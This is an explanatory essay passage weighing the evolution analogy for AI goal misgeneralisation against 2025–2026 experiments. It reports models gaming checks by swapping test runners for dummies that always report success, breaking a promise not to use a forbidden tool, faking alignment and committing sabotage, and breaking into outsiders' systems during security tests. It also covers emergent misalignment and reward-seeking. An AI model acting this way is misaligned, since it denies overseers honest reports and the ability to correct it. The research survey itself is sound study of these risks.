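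Direct evidence can also be incomplete for systems that already exist. In four incidents during security tests, Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic broke into outsiders' computer systems. Anthropic afterwards found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task", but its audits before release hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

### Whether current models are a second case

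Yudkowsky's "one data point" in 2022 was human evolution, which he counted as the only outer optimiser to have produced a general intelligence. Gradient descent now has a claim to be the second. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to make smaller AI systems safer, wrote the training code and used the results to choose what to try next. Yudkowsky required general intelligence in order to exclude systems that can't invent new ways of achieving their goals, such as networks that sort photographs. These agents can, so that purpose gives no reason to exclude them, although he could still answer that a general intelligence must match people at nearly everything, which would keep the number of cases at one.

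It is harder to say whether trained systems have goals. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* describes its author's expectation in 2015 that any AI with remotely intelligent behaviour would have easily observable goals, as animals do. Language models have since learned to hold a conversation about as well as most people, with little or no goal-directed behaviour. If that description is right, a current model is a general intelligence that pursues neither its training objective nor anything else, so it adds no outcome to the count. The description fits a chatbot better than Chen's agents, which spent up to 48 hours trying to raise a score.

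It is also unclear which training objective a model's goals should be compared with. Brown and Young (2026) point out in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that developers train leading models in several stages. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers, then to earn high ratings from people, and then to solve problems whose answers a program can check. A model that cared only about pleasing its raters would have diverged from the objective of predicting text but not from that of earning high ratings.

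These uncertainties matter because a second case could move the estimate in either direction. Under Laplace's rule, a second divergence would raise the estimate to 75%, but a success would return it to 50%, its value before counting the human case. Under the Beta(1, 9) prior, a success would lower it from 18% to 17%. The many models on the market would add few further cases because their makers use similar methods and much of the same text.

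It seems reasonable to include current models in Yudkowsky's class, at least provisionally. But we can't yet say how their cases turned out, because we don't know what goals they pursue, if any. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 address parts of this problem.

### What trained agents pursue in new situations

Brown and Young trained simple agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a small maze. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents learned to find one object each. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents to find a second object, which produced another 96 agents. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, running 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

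The agents mostly had consistent preferences among these objects, though nothing in the training required it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict how often the agent would choose one object over the other. A lead of 1 point means choosing the higher-scored object 73% of the time. Using scores fitted on some pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in other pairs 89.73% of the time.

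The preferences also depended systematically on training. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training tasks.

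This is evidence of something close to goals, and it strengthens the mechanism reading. Where the reward is consistent with more than one goal, the network's design and earlier training help determine which one the agent learns. Researchers can also rerun the training in a different order, which they can't do with human evolution. The experiment gives less support to the likelihood reading, even though it covers 108 agents rather than one species. The agents are all small networks in similar mazes, and many of the test mazes contain no object that the agent ought to prefer, so the results don't show how often goals diverge.

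*CoinRun*'s agent learned to run to the right because the coin had always been there in training. Language models can also learn a wrong rule from correct data. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to pick A rather than the correct answer. For the possibility reading, this example is more useful than the human case because it refutes the claim that gradient descent on accurate examples always teaches a language model what the examples were meant to teach. But picking A could be a habit and needn't involve a goal.

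### Misbehaviour that spreads beyond its training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o, a finished language model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that went unmentioned. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the extra training. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

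Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. They therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent the answers seem to reveal as well as their content.

The parallel with human evolution is weak. People who like sugar seek it out, whereas Betley and colleagues describe their models' behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. So the study shows unwanted behaviour but not a divergent goal. It also doesn't support the idea that systems learn a proxy because it takes less computation than the true measure, since the models did learn the task they were trained on. It does support the broader point that training can have effects far outside the training task, and the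 result surprised researchers in the field.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that wrong goals should be common because so many of them fit the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the schedule of one narrow training task to see whether a different schedule could produce a better-behaved model with an equally low loss, and they found no strong example. They could also predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training began. If these results hold more widely, the starting network makes some solutions that fit the data much more likely than others, so counting the wrong ones reveals little about the risk.

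Other researchers have studied what happens when training itself rewards bad behaviour. One example is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how training assigns reward, such as by altering the tests meant to check a program. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from the company's production training, after giving it documents that described the available hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarise the result as strong and consistent misalignment, which included sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to be aligned.

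Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained two models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, with reinforcement learning. Both discovered the hacks and learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models also cheated more in environments they had never seen. But both scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test, as it had before training.

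Both models could develop emergent misalignment, because they did so when trained on written examples, the method Betley and colleagues used. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks but gave them only a mild inclination to use those tricks. A model with a strong desire for reward should have looked hard for new ways to cheat, but these models often tried one exploit and stopped. The researchers say that longer training, or training on less similar tasks, might have produced a more general drive.

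Their results count against the likelihood reading. Both teams rewarded cheating, but one got broad misalignment and the other got almost none. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment on openly available models, misalignment appeared in some runs but not in others. The outcome seems to depend on the model, the text about cheating in its training data, or other details of training. A single frequency for all outer optimisers, estimated from humans, would not show these differences, which developers need to know about.

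### Models that follow the grader

Unlike early humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness, language models can read about how developers train them, so they could learn to pursue what training rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, meaning whatever assigns the score. OpenAI conducted the study jointly with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems.

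Asking the model isn't reliable, since it may act on a belief without mentioning it. The researchers instead made two copies of each model and trained them on opposite sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader preferred programs written with list comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership preferred for-loops, which are two ways of writing the same repeated operation. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They then measured

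grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers for-loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, and one that always obeys the leadership has a gap of −100.

The team applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed fairly close to zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then faced a task it couldn't finish without that tool. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than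 in the early one.

To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers also calculated it for models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The gap was 86 points for the model based on GPT-OSS 120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. It changed much less for the model based on Kimi K2.5.

This appears to be the opposite of the human case, since the o3 versions moved closer to the source of their training signal. It weakens the version of the mechanism reading in which a system ends up with proxies because the true measure is too hard to represent. But it isn't reassuring, because a model that faithfully pursued its reward would still fail its developers if that reward were a poor stand-in for the goal they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem goal misspecification and separates it from goal misgeneralisation.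 In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

The test also doesn't show whether the model wants a high score for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the experiment, defines reward-seeking by how strongly a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour. By that definition, a model that seeks approval only to stop developers from changing some other goal is also a reward-seeker. Such a model would resemble the AI that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which goes to corner A until nobody can retrain it. A model with a large grader gap could therefore have no goal divergence or complete goal divergence.

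### Repairing known failures

Chen and colleagues provide evidence about correction, which the human case does not. Their agents tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents shared their results and tried a series of training methods, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

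The agents had to improve a model on three to five tests at once. For each test, the researchers calculated the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root of the product. A method with shares of 80%, 80% and 0% would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average is 53%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

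For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures the researchers had made proposals for, although the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. In a separate trial, an agent built from Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

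For the failures in the study, these results are a reason to lower the probability that developers fail to correct a problem. They don't show that anyone corrected a divergent goal. A model that stops lying on several tests may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognising what a grader will reward, as Højmark's o3 versions did.

Chen and colleagues add that agents can't work on a failure that nobody has a test for. Some failures may be too rare or minor in today's models for anyone to have written a test, yet become dangerous in more capable successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is harder to check, AI agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it wasn't.

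Suppose 60% of serious divergences are of kinds that researchers can test for, and better methods reduce the chance of failing to correct those from 30% to 10%. If the chance stays at 30% for all the others, the overall figure is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

Human evolution can't supply the 60%, and neither can a study that includes only known failures.

### An argument that doesn't mention evolution

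A reader commenting on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objected to the post's title, saying that the real argument is abstract and makes no reference to evolution. If a training process adjusts a system with many parts until its loss is low, nobody can tell from the low loss alone how the parts achieve it. Without further study, nobody can predict with much confidence how the system will behave outside its training. The reader called evolution "a piece of evidence for the argument", perhaps the central example, but neither the only evidence nor an argument in itself.

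A little algebra makes the same point. Suppose a program learns from three examples that the output should equal the input: 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 2. The formulas

x

x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

both fit all three examples perfectly. For an input of 3, the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Knowing that the program made no mistakes in training doesn't tell anyone which formula it learned.

The post's author thinks people should stop using analogies for AI altogether and learn about it directly. In the author's view, the analogy with evolution isn't close enough to prove the strong conclusion, so it only leaves people with a false sense that they understand AI. The author compares this with teaching someone how rockets move in space, where a student who asks what familiar motion it resembles should be told that it resembles nothing they have met. Another reader also wanted to give up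 the analogies, and considered even human learning, a closer match than evolution, less relevant than experiments on language models.

This is good advice for anyone making an estimate, but it is too strict for teaching. The human case shows people why the second formula could matter, because it involves a mind that does something surprising for reasons they can recognise in themselves. It misleads them only if they also take it as evidence that the second formula is the usual one. The abstract argument gives developers a reason to try the program on an input of 3, but it doesn't suggest that the output will be 9.
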